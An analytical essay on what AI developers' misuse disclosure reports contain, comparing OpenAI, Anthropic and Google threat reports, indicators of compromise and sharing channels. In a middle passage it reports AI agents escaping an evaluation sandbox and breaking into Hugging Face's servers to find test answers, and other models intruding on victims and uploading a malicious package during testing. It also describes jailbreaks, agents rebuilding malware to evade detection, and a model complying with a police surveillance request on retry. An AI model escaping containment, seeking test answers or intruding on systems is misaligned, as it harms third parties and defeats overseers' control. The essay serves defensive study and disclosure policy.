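# What AI developers' misuse disclosure reports should contain and whom they should reach

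## What a misuse disclosure is and what it is not

A misuse disclosure is any communication, public or private, in which an AI developer tells others how people used its model to do harm. A developer here means a company that both trains a model and serves it to users, and so holds logs of what users asked for and what the model did in response. Most of that activity is ordinary work, but some is fraud, propaganda, hacking or espionage. Since 2024, several developers have published reports on the cases they found. They also tell victims, governments and one another about cases in private. Developers still largely decide for themselves what to disclose and to whom.

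In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected users breaking into other organisations' computer systems with the help of its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), they belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group. They targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, during which it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It published its account in November.

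The phrase "as appropriate" leaves a lot to judgement. An early warning reaches a target while the intruders are still active, but it contains little information, and investigators can say much more ten days later. The target wants to know which of its passwords the intruders hold. Security teams elsewhere want the internet addresses behind the attack, and another AI developer wants to know how the accounts behaved, in case the same people sign up there next. Other attackers can read whatever goes into a public report. Anthropic did not say whether any of the thirty targets had already noticed the intruders, and quite possibly some had not. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins that the company's own models committed during testing, which the two victims it managed to reach had not detected.

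Developers disclose misuse publicly through threat reports, which are usually sets of case studies. These reports are meant for defenders, meaning anyone who can use a disclosure to prevent or limit harm, such as a network security team, a social media platform, another developer or a public authority. Many case studies include an attribution, a judgement about who is behind an operation, with a stated level of confidence. Some also estimate uplift, meaning how much more harm the actor could do with the model than without it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists sharing last, after detecting, investigating and attributing misuse, banning accounts and strengthening safeguards, and Anthropic shares "when relevant".

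### Two older practices

Cybersecurity already had two ways of passing on dangerous information before AI developers needed one. One is threat intelligence sharing, in which organisations exchange knowledge about the attackers who target them. The US standards institute NIST (2017) defines threat information as anything related to a threat that might help an organisation protect itself or detect an actor's activities. Much of it comes as indicators of compromise (IOCs), traces that others can search for in their own systems, such as a domain, an IP address or a file hash. Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) describe how an attacker works. They stay useful longer than IOCs because an attacker can rent a new server in minutes but needs more time to learn a new way of working. Analysts often describe TTPs using the vocabulary of ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker techniques maintained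 by the US non-profit MITRE. Many industries share threat information through a membership body called an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). Packt's *Threat intelligence sharing*, a textbook chapter, gives finance and healthcare as examples and explains that if every bank knows the methods attackers use on banks, each bank is harder to attack. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016) advises members of such arrangements to agree on rules for how far information may travel. The usual tool is the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that tell recipients how far they may pass something on. The sharing has no natural end because the attackers remain active.

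Coordinated vulnerability disclosure starts from a flaw in a product, whether or not anyone has attacked it. Someone finds the flaw and reports it privately to the vendor or to a coordinator. The vendor checks the report and writes a patch, the parties publish, and the people who run the software install the patch. The CERT Coordination Center, based in the United States, has coordinated such cases since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to CVD* defines the process as running from gathering information from finders to telling the public about flaws and their mitigations. The guide also describes it more simply, as the finder asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is "no one". The report stays private at first because an attacker who learns of a flaw before a remedy exists has the advantage over everyone running the software. The center warns that a public notice with no course of action can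 give attackers that advantage. Vendors and finders argue about deadlines, but both are working towards the point where users have installed the patch and an attacker gains nothing against them by reading the advisory.

### Why the developer's position is different

Neither threat intelligence nor vulnerability disclosure is a good model for the position of a developer disclosing misuse. A misuse disclosure resembles threat intelligence because it concerns an adversary, and it resembles vulnerability disclosure because it concerns a product that somebody misused.

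Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that a social media site usually sees an influence operation once its posts are circulating, while Anthropic may see it when the operators are still choosing targets and writing material. Anthropic loses sight of the operation once it goes live, so a developer can learn early what operators intend but knows little about what they achieve. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia. The operators' inputs suggested that they were working on hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. Claude's output was also unreliable in the 2025 espionage case, where it sometimes reported stolen credentials that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. The victim's network records would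 often settle such questions, and the developer does not have them, which is another reason to contact the victim early.

The developer also supplied the tool, so it can cut the attacker off from its model, which an ordinary threat analyst cannot do. But a full account of the attack also shows what the developer's safeguards missed, and the developer often can't patch the problem as a vendor would patch a bug. It can improve the classifiers that screen for misuse, but removing the underlying ability would take it away from everyone. Anthropic defends its decision to keep releasing capable models by arguing that the abilities the intruders used also help people defend networks.

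The developer also has interests of its own. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. One spread the complaint that data centres were raising household electricity bills. OpenAI tied the other to a network of accounts on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT user data had leaked. OpenAI was therefore both investigator and target, and it had a large stake in data centres. It also presented AI infrastructure as a foundation of American technological leadership. To its credit, it placed the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence operation spreads. Disclosures can also involve commercial rivals. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) highlighted that Anthropic's September report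 named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese labs it accused of copying its models. Outsiders can't inspect the logs, so they have to rely on a company with a stake in the findings, though that stake doesn't make the findings false.

Banning an account does not end misuse the way a patch fixes a software flaw. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes "programmatic account cycling", in which attackers automate the supply of new accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) uses the word "recidivism" for an influence operation, probably Russian, that was using ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other models. A model's refusal may not stop misuse either. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model declined.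 The same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

Stolen access makes this worse. An API key is the credential a customer's software uses to call a model. Anthropic found suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group attacking new targets for about three weeks with a key taken from a victim, and a hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. This activity appears in the developer's logs under the legitimate customer's name, so the first account an investigator wants to shut down may belong to another victim. Information about how these actors work stays useful long after the ban, especially to other developers whose models they may try next.

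Both older practices can apply to a single case. Google Threat Intelligence Group found criminals preparing to exploit a zero-day (a flaw unknown to the vendor) in a popular open-source administration tool. Google concluded with high confidence that they had used an AI model to find it, though probably not one of Google's. It reported the flaw to the vendor and wrote publicly about the criminals. A developer can also learn of unpatched flaws in other companies' products. One espionage group that Anthropic tracked had an automated workflow on Claude that produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network appliances in a month. Such findings should go privately to the appliance vendors before anyone publishes the details.

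### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is an industry body through which six companies (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) share safety and security information. They have done so under a voluntary agreement since March 2025. The FMF's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, separates three activities that people often treat as one.

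| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a defined period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Many-way | One-way, typically from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
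| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

Information sharing depends on trust, and participants offer what they know in anticipation of trouble. Incident reporting begins when an event meets a definition, and a law or an order usually requires it. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) would send near-misses and weak signals through the voluntary channels because it thinks a broad duty to report would make the serious cases hard to find. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing forum can itself trigger a duty to report. The warning is plausible, but the FMF's members would have to do the reporting, and a regulator might reasonably want to see more near-misses than they would volunteer. Two days after the brief, the FMF told a NIST workshop that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

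Misuse disclosure falls under all three columns. In the 2025 espionage case, warning a target whose network the intruders had entered was part of incident response. Notifying an authority counts as sharing if the developer does so voluntarily and as reporting if a formal requirement calls for it. The November publication was information sharing, though a published report goes one way and the FMF has an exchange in mind. The FMF's description of incident response does not fit the victim well. It describes the response as led mainly by the "affected developer's" own technical, legal and security teams, which suits an incident inside the developer's systems. In a misuse case, the break-in is in another organisation's network, and that organisation may have no relationship with the developer.

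### Three borderline cases

A researcher who finds a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and reports it to the developer is making a vulnerability disclosure. The report describes a flaw in the developer's product, which may not have harmed anyone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, treat jailbreak reports this way and propose a clearing house, modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, that would tell every affected developer at once under a limited embargo. They report that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete route for such reports. For chemical, biological and nuclear risks that route requires a non-disclosure agreement, while Anthropic runs an open channel for cyber jailbreaks of one model. Barton-Cooper once emailed xAI evidence of a jailbreak that had produced instructions for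 a chemical weapon, and received an automated reply.

The software analogy is not perfect here either. Google holds that fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Either way, a researcher's report of a jailbreak is not itself a misuse disclosure, but it can lead to one if the developer searches its logs, finds that criminals had used the same jailbreak, and tells somebody.

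A developer's announcement of a dangerous capability that nobody has misused falls outside the definition of a misuse disclosure. The Frontier Model Forum does list "capabilities of concern" among the things its members may share, and it gives a voluntary briefing to a government agency as an example of information sharing. But the announcement rests on the developer's own tests, with no actor to identify and no indicator to search for, so defenders can only use it to prepare. It can still be important. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount that the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch over its reported cyber capabilities and an alleged jailbreak. A finding that nobody misused a model does belong in a misuse disclosure, because it describes what users did. Anthropic made such a statement in September 2026, when it reported that it had found no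 malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models.

The hardest case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how OpenAI's own agents escaped their isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and entered Hugging Face's servers to look for answers to their test. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, then notified Hugging Face and published its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI had also made an ordinary vulnerability disclosure by 8 July, before the agents entered Hugging Face, by telling the software company JFrog about a flaw in JFrog's product that the agents had exploited.

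This is hard for the victim to tell apart from misuse. Hugging Face needed to know which credentials the intruders had taken and which machines they had reached, just as the target of a criminal would. In response, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three break-ins before the victims knew about them. It identified all three on 24 July, sent notifications on 27 July and disclosed the break-ins on 30 July. It also gave indicators to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, where one of its models had uploaded a malicious package.

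Even so, these events fall outside the definition, because no person used the model to do harm. They are incidents at the developer, and incident reporting and response fit them better. When a developer reports on a malicious user, it has reason to withhold details that the user could read and adapt to. In these incidents, the developer is disclosing its own failure, and secrecy may protect the developer itself. Anthropic said it withheld most of the transcripts to protect the affected organisations.

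## What the developers' public reports contain today

The public threat reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share no template, and the differences affect who can use each report and for what.

### How the reports developed

Microsoft and OpenAI published the first reports in February 2024. Both described the same five hacking groups, linked to the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, that had used OpenAI's models. The groups mostly used the models for routine tasks such as translation, debugging and looking up public information. OpenAI described each group in a few sentences. Its later reports are longer and cover more kinds of misuse. Its June 2025 report describes ten cases, including a scam probably run from Cambodia, comment spam apparently from the Philippines and deceptive employment schemes.

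Google began reporting in January 2025 with an analysis of how state-backed groups used its Gemini models. According to Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience*, the groups were troubleshooting code, researching vulnerabilities and developing tools, but they mostly failed to get past Gemini's safeguards or gain new offensive abilities. That November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had begun using malware that relied on AI to change its behaviour while running. Google published further reports in February, May, September and November 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, says the September report covered espionage groups, criminals and influence operators, some of whom were stealing access to paid AI services.

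Anthropic published its first threat report in March 2025 and others that August and November. The November report covered only the 2025 espionage case, and security researchers criticised it for giving no indicators. The September 2026 report is far broader and includes indicators for many of its cases.

The number of cases in OpenAI's reports fell from ten in June 2025 to seven in February 2026 and two in June 2026.

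The reports' findings go out of date quickly. In September 2026 Google had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system to find and exploit zero-days in real targets, according to the security news site CyberInsider. Ten weeks later it reported a similar attack, in which an AI system studied newly released patches, inferred which flaws they fixed and attacked with no human involved, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). The vendors already knew about those flaws, so Google's September statement about zero-days may still hold.

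### The reports side by side

The table compares five reports from 2026. Where a developer's two reports differ, the cell gives the month.

| | OpenAI, February and June | Anthropic, September | Google Threat Intelligence Group, May and September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Dated by month of issue | Operations that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026 | Developments since Google's previous report |
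| Cases | February: two scams, four influence operations and one case resembling social engineering. June: two influence operations | Seven harm areas, including nine influence cases | May: six themes, with examples under each. September: examples include a mass theft of credentials |
| How chosen | February: recent disruptions. June: campaigns from China about US technology policy | The "most notable and novel" activity, which Anthropic calls untypical | New developments in how attackers use AI |
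| Indicators | Names of fake brands, front companies and hashtags in the text. June: no separate list | Lists under many cases, with IP addresses, domains, Telegram group IDs and social media accounts | May: no list |
| Techniques | February: scams in three steps, "ping", "zing" and "sting". June: Breakout Scale for reach | Stages of each attack in Anthropic's own terms; Breakout Scale for influence operations | May: tables of ATT&CK techniques and of techniques from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue for AI systems |
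| Attribution | Usually a country, with "likely" or "very likely"; sometimes a type of organisation | A code for each actor; often a named company or state body, in some cases with a confidence level | May: established names for many groups; others unnamed |
| Measures | Account bans | Bans on accounts and organisations, new detection methods, some warnings to victims | May: disabled accounts and other assets, improved safeguards, one flaw reported to a vendor |
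| Recipients | June: none named | Mostly categories, such as "authorities and industry partners" | May: an unnamed software vendor |
| Totals | June: none | Counts within cases, such as 16 banned accounts in one Iranian case | May: none |

These cases don't show how common misuse is. Anthropic says it picked unusual ones. OpenAI picked its June cases by theme, and introduced them by describing its mission as building "democratic AI" and disrupting misuse by authoritarian regimes. The mix of countries in that report therefore reflects OpenAI's choice of subject much more than where misuse comes from. Anthropic's influence cases cover a wider range, including an operation that it tied to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a French advertising agency and an Iranian opposition movement in exile.

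A separate, broader Anthropic study covers 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Otto, Google's November report counted 22 zero-day flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. This count doesn't show how many of the attackers used AI.

The reports also suit different readers. Anthropic's lists are most useful to a network security team. Anthropic prints web addresses in "defanged" form, altered so that nobody opens them by accident. For a network of about 70 fake news sites, it published a sample and made the full list available separately. The hashtags and screenshots in OpenAI's June report would be more useful to a journalist or a social media platform. Google's May report gives a security team no addresses to search for, but a team that organises its defences by ATT&CK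 can look up each technique by its code. For its February 2026 report, however, Google made indicators available to registered users, according to iAfrica's *Google warns of rising AI use by state-backed hackers in late 2025*.

Anthropic goes furthest in naming the firms involved. Those it identified include LKM Company, the French agency behind the fake news sites, and BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul company that sold a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. It also tells readers when it is less sure. It had only low confidence that the person recruiting informants among Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security. OpenAI was more reserved in June. It thought one group of users probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients, but it did not name the company. It could not establish which institution the other group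 belonged to.

Each company also has its own names for the people it tracks. Anthropic numbers them as "Generative Threat Groups" (GTGs), OpenAI gives operations punning titles such as "Fish Food", and Google often uses labels that security teams already know, such as APT27. A defender who reads about GTG-20006 needs to know whether it is a new group or a known one under another name. Anthropic calls its attribution of GTG-20006 consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian espionage group. Without such a cross-reference, readers can mistake two reports on the same group for reports on different groups.

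Anthropic and OpenAI both disclose some of the requests their models refused and some they complied with. In June, OpenAI's models refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying. When another user asked for the design of a system to monitor online opinion, the models gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it. Anthropic reports its model's failures more frankly. It describes a Chinese police case in which Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest but, when the user asked again, wrote one that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". In a related case, Claude complied across many sessions without any intervention. These admissions help other developers, who may have the same gaps, and make the rest of the report somewhat easier to trust.

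The reports are vaguest about who else received the information. Anthropic names the sources of two tips it received. One came from OpenAI, and the other from INPACT and its project All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates the Russian mercenary group. When Anthropic shares information with others, it usually identifies them only as "industry partners" or "authorities". A developer can have good reasons not to name a victim or a police force, but readers cannot check whether the organisations that needed a warning got one.

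### Developers that publish nothing comparable

Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the other members of the Frontier Model Forum, do not appear to regularly publish misuse cases from their own models' logs. Microsoft helped start the practice in 2024 and still publishes a great deal on hacking groups, but mostly from what it sees in its customers' systems. Meta has for years reported on influence operations it removed from Facebook and Instagram, but those reports cover fake accounts and contain little about how people use Meta's AI models.

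Elon Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot do not appear to publish anything comparable either. This may be partly because many of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and a developer can't see what people do with a downloaded copy. That only partly excuses them, because they also serve models to users from their own servers, where they can observe use much as OpenAI and Anthropic can.

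The public record consists almost entirely of what three American companies chose to say about activity that they noticed. Misuse of Chinese models appears in it second-hand. According to OpenAI, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports that pointed to an effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The reports also suggested that the effort relied on AI models, especially Chinese ones, running on its own machines. If the user had edited the reports with one of those models instead, OpenAI would probably have seen none of this.

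### Why Google can check more than the others

Google owns Mandiant, a firm that companies call in after a break-in. Google Threat Intelligence Group based its May report on Mandiant's investigations, Gemini, and its own research. Gemini's logs can show an attacker asking for help with a piece of malware. If Mandiant finds that malware in a victim's network, that shows the attacker finished and used it. With both kinds of evidence, Google can sometimes tell how much the model contributed to a real attack. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on outsiders for evidence from victims.

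This also lets Google report on attacks that involved other companies' models. In the zero-day case it disclosed in May, the evidence of AI use was the long explanatory notes, textbook formatting and invented severity score in the attackers' script. Google did not explain why it thought the model was not Gemini, but it can search Gemini's logs, so it can presumably judge that better than an outside investigator could.

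Several of Google's later findings came from the attackers' own infrastructure, which can provide evidence whichever model the attackers use. CyberInsider reports that Google found an exposed server running a system of AI agents, with the agents' instruction files still on it. That system later appeared as a dashboard for sorting and checking more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets. In the November case, according to Otto, Google inferred from comments in the hackers' code that they spoke Russian, and it identified French media, entertainment and education websites as targets from victim data on their server.

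Developers can also find that misuse achieved little by checking their logs against what happened outside their systems. The Google Threat Intelligence Group saw influence operators use AI to draft articles and produce other material, but as of May it had not found this material in circulation. Anthropic and OpenAI can also check influence operations this way, because the posts are public. Anthropic matched one text that Claude had written for a Russian state-media operation to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views. It could not tell what share of the outlets' output had passed through Claude.

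Two companies may each have only part of the information about a break-in. The Russian group that Anthropic linked to Midnight Blizzard reached some of its targets through hotel Wi-Fi, a method Microsoft had described in July 2026, two months before Anthropic published. Anthropic mentions Microsoft's report, so a careful reader can connect the two accounts.

Google's reports draw on several kinds of evidence, and a reader often can't tell which kind supports a given statement. The May report describes an attacker who tried to identify the exact computer a high-value target used and asked a language model for photographs of the target with it. Google does not say there which model this was or how it knows about the request. Google also sells threat intelligence, so it has a commercial reason to keep some of the detail for customers.

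### What a developer's logs cannot show

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, no developer has a log of it. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, a newsletter essay, rates developers' logs as the clearest and most detailed evidence of how attackers use AI, but predicts that they will become less informative. It gives three conditions, any one of which would lead attackers to leave the developers' services:

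- Open-weight models become roughly as cost-effective as the models that developers serve.
- Safeguards become too strict for attackers to get their work done.
- Most attacks turn out not to need the best models.

The second condition is awkward for developers because, if it holds, better safeguards would leave them with less to report. So far, criminals seem to have moved only partly to freely downloadable models, and they still go to considerable trouble to reach the strongest ones. One group that Anthropic tracked attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying to reach an unreleased version of Claude, and failed. The group probably wouldn't have bothered if a freely downloadable model had served it as well. But many tasks don't need the strongest model, and if developers reported fewer attacks next year, it would be hard to know whether attacks had declined or moved to models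 that nobody monitors.

An operator can also use a developer's model to build a system and then run it on a different model. A consultant in Mali used Claude to write software for a national surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform runs on a local model in the customer's facilities. Anthropic banned the consultant and acknowledged that the ban stopped the design work but did not affect the platform.

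Evidence from victims can fill some of the gap, but it is also limited. Investigators have to use leftover files and the speed of an attack to infer whether AI was involved, and attackers can disguise both. Many victims also never report attacks, and the newsletter essay cites a US Justice Department finding that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement.

Other operations leave traces with several developers, each of which sees only part of the activity. OpenAI warned in February 2026 that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. A man in Bangladesh used Claude to write fake news and about 1,500 image prompts. Claude can't generate images, so Anthropic thinks he probably took the prompts to another company's model. Google found a Chinese-linked group using software that pooled accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. The automated system Google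 described in November combined frontier models with locally hosted ones, so the developers' logs, even combined, would have covered only part of the operation.

Splitting the work between AI services makes an operation harder to recognise, because a request to debug code or translate a message looks ordinary when seen without the requests sent to other services. Developers can help one another by sharing leads. After OpenAI told Anthropic about suspicious users who had returned to its platform, Anthropic searched its own accounts and found someone producing batches of fifty tweets to imitate grassroots opinion in Kenya. Anthropic put the campaign in the lowest category for reach.

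Even activity that passes entirely through one developer's model gets into a report only if somebody notices it. Outside tips alerted Anthropic to two of the nine influence operations in its September report, the Kenyan one and a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, although it already held the logs for both. Its own systems may have been about to flag the accounts, or may have missed them. Nobody outside a developer can tell how many similar operations remain unnoticed in its logs.

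## Which indicators defenders can use

Anthropic's November 2025 report on the Chinese espionage group it calls GTG-1002 contained almost nothing that a security team could search for. Anthropic claimed that the group had Claude do 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, at several operations a second, while people picked the targets and approved the main steps. But the report described the group's tools only by type, such as network scanners and password crackers, and published no IP addresses, domains or file hashes.

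Kevin Beaumont, a UK-based security researcher, objected the next day that the report had "no indicators of compromise" and that defenders could already detect the off-the-shelf techniques in it. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* also quoted Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted to know which tasks AI had really sped up, where the model had made things up and how often people had to step in. She asked for prompts, code samples and failures. A network team can't search its logs for most of that, but it would help the team judge what to prepare for.

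The Stack, a technology news site, collected more criticism. An offensive security specialist who goes by djnn pointed out that such a report normally lets other organisations check their own networks, and asked how a response team was supposed to recognise an AI agent. A month earlier, the security company Volexity had published indicators for a suspected China-linked group that it thought was using language models. In *Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn’t See Coming!* (2025), a post that the AI Incident Database reprinted, the security researcher Thomas Roccia had already found the same gaps in Anthropic's March 2025 report.

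Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, replied that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, and had chosen not to publish them. Sharing them this way only helps organisations that have an agreement. GTG-1002's targets included chemical manufacturers, and many such companies probably have no arrangement with an AI developer. A later section covers the arguments for withholding indicators.

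Anthropic had a better answer to some of Easterly's questions. It admitted in its report that Claude invented findings, and it included a timeline in which Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework around the model was the hardest part and that people had to do it. Beaumont's point about off-the-shelf techniques also weakens the case for publishing hashes, because a hash of a common open-source scanner would match the copies legitimate security testers use. The IP addresses the group attacked from would have been more useful.

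### The pyramid of pain

David Bianco's *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013) ranks indicators by how much trouble it causes an attacker when defenders detect and block them. Bianco wrote it after Mandiant published a report on APT1, a hacking group that Mandiant tied to the Chinese army. The report had seven appendices of technical detail. Bianco noticed that defenders focused on the long list of domains and paid little attention to the appendix describing traces left by more than 40 of the group's tools.

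The table starts at the bottom of the pyramid, with the indicators that are easiest to change.

| Indicator | Example | What the attacker must do once defenders block it |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | The fingerprint of one malware file | Change a single bit of the file |
| IP address | A server that sends commands to malware | Move to another server or proxy |
| Domain name | The address of a fake login page | Register and host a new one, which can take a day or two to work everywhere |
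| Network or host artefact | A misspelt browser name in web requests | Work out what gave the tool away and fix it |
| Tool | A password stealer that defenders can recognise in many versions | Find or write a replacement and learn to use it |
| TTP | Logging in to other machines with stolen password hashes | Learn a new way of working |

The ranking leaves out how easy an indicator is for a defender to use. File hashes rank lowest, but a match is almost never a false alarm and most security products can check for one. Detecting a TTP means searching logs for behaviour that legitimate users may share. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense released a detection method in 2023 that builds on Bianco's idea. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) explains that the higher up the pyramid a defender can detect an attacker, the harder it is for the attacker to evade detection.

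Bianco advises defenders to read a threat report paragraph by paragraph, asking whether each one contains something they can detect and where it falls on the pyramid. Anthropic's GTG-1002 report has material for the top level. It describes how the intruders took certificates from configuration files and tested stolen credentials against internal systems. But this description would fit many other intrusions, so defenders who already look for these techniques learn little from it.

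### When AI rebuilds the malware

GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September 2026 report, is a hard test for the pyramid. The group had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its malware. Anthropic found that when a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the product stopped detecting it, then put the new version on disposable servers, ready for use. Other AI workflows researched and registered domains and set up the servers that sent phishing emails. The human operators stepped in mostly to adjust these workflows' instructions.

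The group had therefore automated the replacement of hashes, addresses and domains, which were easy to replace anyway. The more serious change is to artefacts and tools, in the middle of the pyramid. Bianco valued these because detecting them forced the attacker to rebuild, and GTG-20006 had agents to do that work. Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", though it adds that attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory". It doesn't say how long a rebuild took or how often the group needed one, so it is hard to tell how far the group stayed ahead of security products.

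A published hash of this malware would do little to stop the group's next attack, but it would help an organisation find out whether the group had already broken in, because the old file may still be on a disk or recorded in a log. Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations that the group had targeted, and each would want to run that search. They couldn't rely on the antivirus software on an infected machine, because some of the group's malware blocked the security updates that would deliver the new signature. How long indicators stay useful also affects when to publish them, which a later section covers.

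"Fuzzy" hashes, which are similar for similar files, can be more useful to defenders than ordinary ones. Bianco ranks them with tools, well above ordinary hashes. They might catch some rebuilt malware, but an agent that keeps editing a file until nothing detects it could presumably evade them too.

The group's methods were harder to replace. It used device code phishing, which tricks people into approving the attacker's login on a genuine sign-in page. It kept its access by registering its own devices in victims' cloud accounts, and it read their WhatsApp messages by linking a companion device to their accounts. Whatever the malware looks like, a company can restrict device code logins and review newly registered devices, and anyone can check which devices are linked to their WhatsApp account. Anthropic says none of the cyber operations in its September report relied on an entirely new technique,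 which suggests that AI has so far helped attackers more with replacing files and servers quickly than with inventing ways to break in.

### Indicators only a developer has

An AI developer can see how attackers open accounts, how they pay, where they connect from, what software they run the model with and what they ask it to do. Most of this never appears on the victim's network, so the victim's security team can't search for it, though other organisations can.

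**Accounts and payments.** Anthropic says operators affiliated with Alibaba ran the largest campaign to copy its models that it has measured. One of their two main pools contained nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that relied on disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the operators quickly moved to the other pool, so a list of the banned accounts would be of little use. The combination of signs could still help other developers spot new fraudulent accounts, and card issuers and email providers could look for it too. Many honest customers use virtual cards, so a developer would need to see several of these signs together before banning anyone.

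**Proxy networks.** Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An address in such a network therefore identifies the reseller and is only weak evidence of who sent a particular request. Another developer can still use it to decide which traffic to examine, but it is much less useful to a company's network team, which could block an ordinary household.

A case about dating apps is the best example of giving each recipient indicators it can act on. The operators ran more than 20 versions of an app in which AI personas outnumbered real people three to one, and Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Anthropic kept the public list short, publishing the operators' domains, two app package names, and a proxy address with the month it saw the proxy in use. It told Apple and Google privately which publisher accounts were involved and how the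 apps got through store review. It also told other AI companies how the operators were using those companies' models.

**Agent frameworks.** Two of the groups in the September report used PentAGI or similar public software, which coordinates AI agents to test systems for weaknesses. Such a framework tends to give a model the same instructions and tools each time, so developers and cloud companies that host models could probably recognise it across accounts. Legitimate security testers use these frameworks too, so finding one is reason to examine an account more closely but not enough to ban it.

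A victim's security team has to recognise an AI agent from the outside, and djnn asked how it could. Volexity relied on a combination of the campaign's pace, its variety and some nonsensical decisions, and warned that no single sign was conclusive.

**Stolen API keys.** The key's owner needs to hear about a theft first, and may be paying for the attacker's use of the model. A French-speaking hacktivist built a scanner that looked for keys in public software containers, tested them and rotated between them so that the traffic blended in with the rightful owners'. Another group took several AI providers' keys from a single vendor, so one developer's investigation could uncover stolen keys to its competitors' models. A public report shouldn't include the keys, but it can list the places where attackers find them. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched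 them for credentials, and any company with an app can run the same search on its own code.

**Prompts.** Roccia was especially unhappy that Anthropic's March 2025 report left out the attackers' prompts. He calls malicious prompts "indicators of prompt compromise". His definition, which the security vendor Anvilogic quotes, covers anything in a prompt that suggests someone is exploiting, abusing or misusing the model. He built NOVA, an open-source tool that searches prompts by keyword, by meaning and with a language model's judgement. Since he didn't have the real prompts, he made up likely ones for the report's four cases and wrote NOVA rules to catch them.

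The idea is difficult because malicious prompts can look legitimate. For a recruitment scam, Roccia invented a prompt asking for a job advert to sound professional and read like native English, which an honest employer might also request. In the dating app case, the operators' instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed how the scheme made money. GTG-1002's requests also looked legitimate individually.

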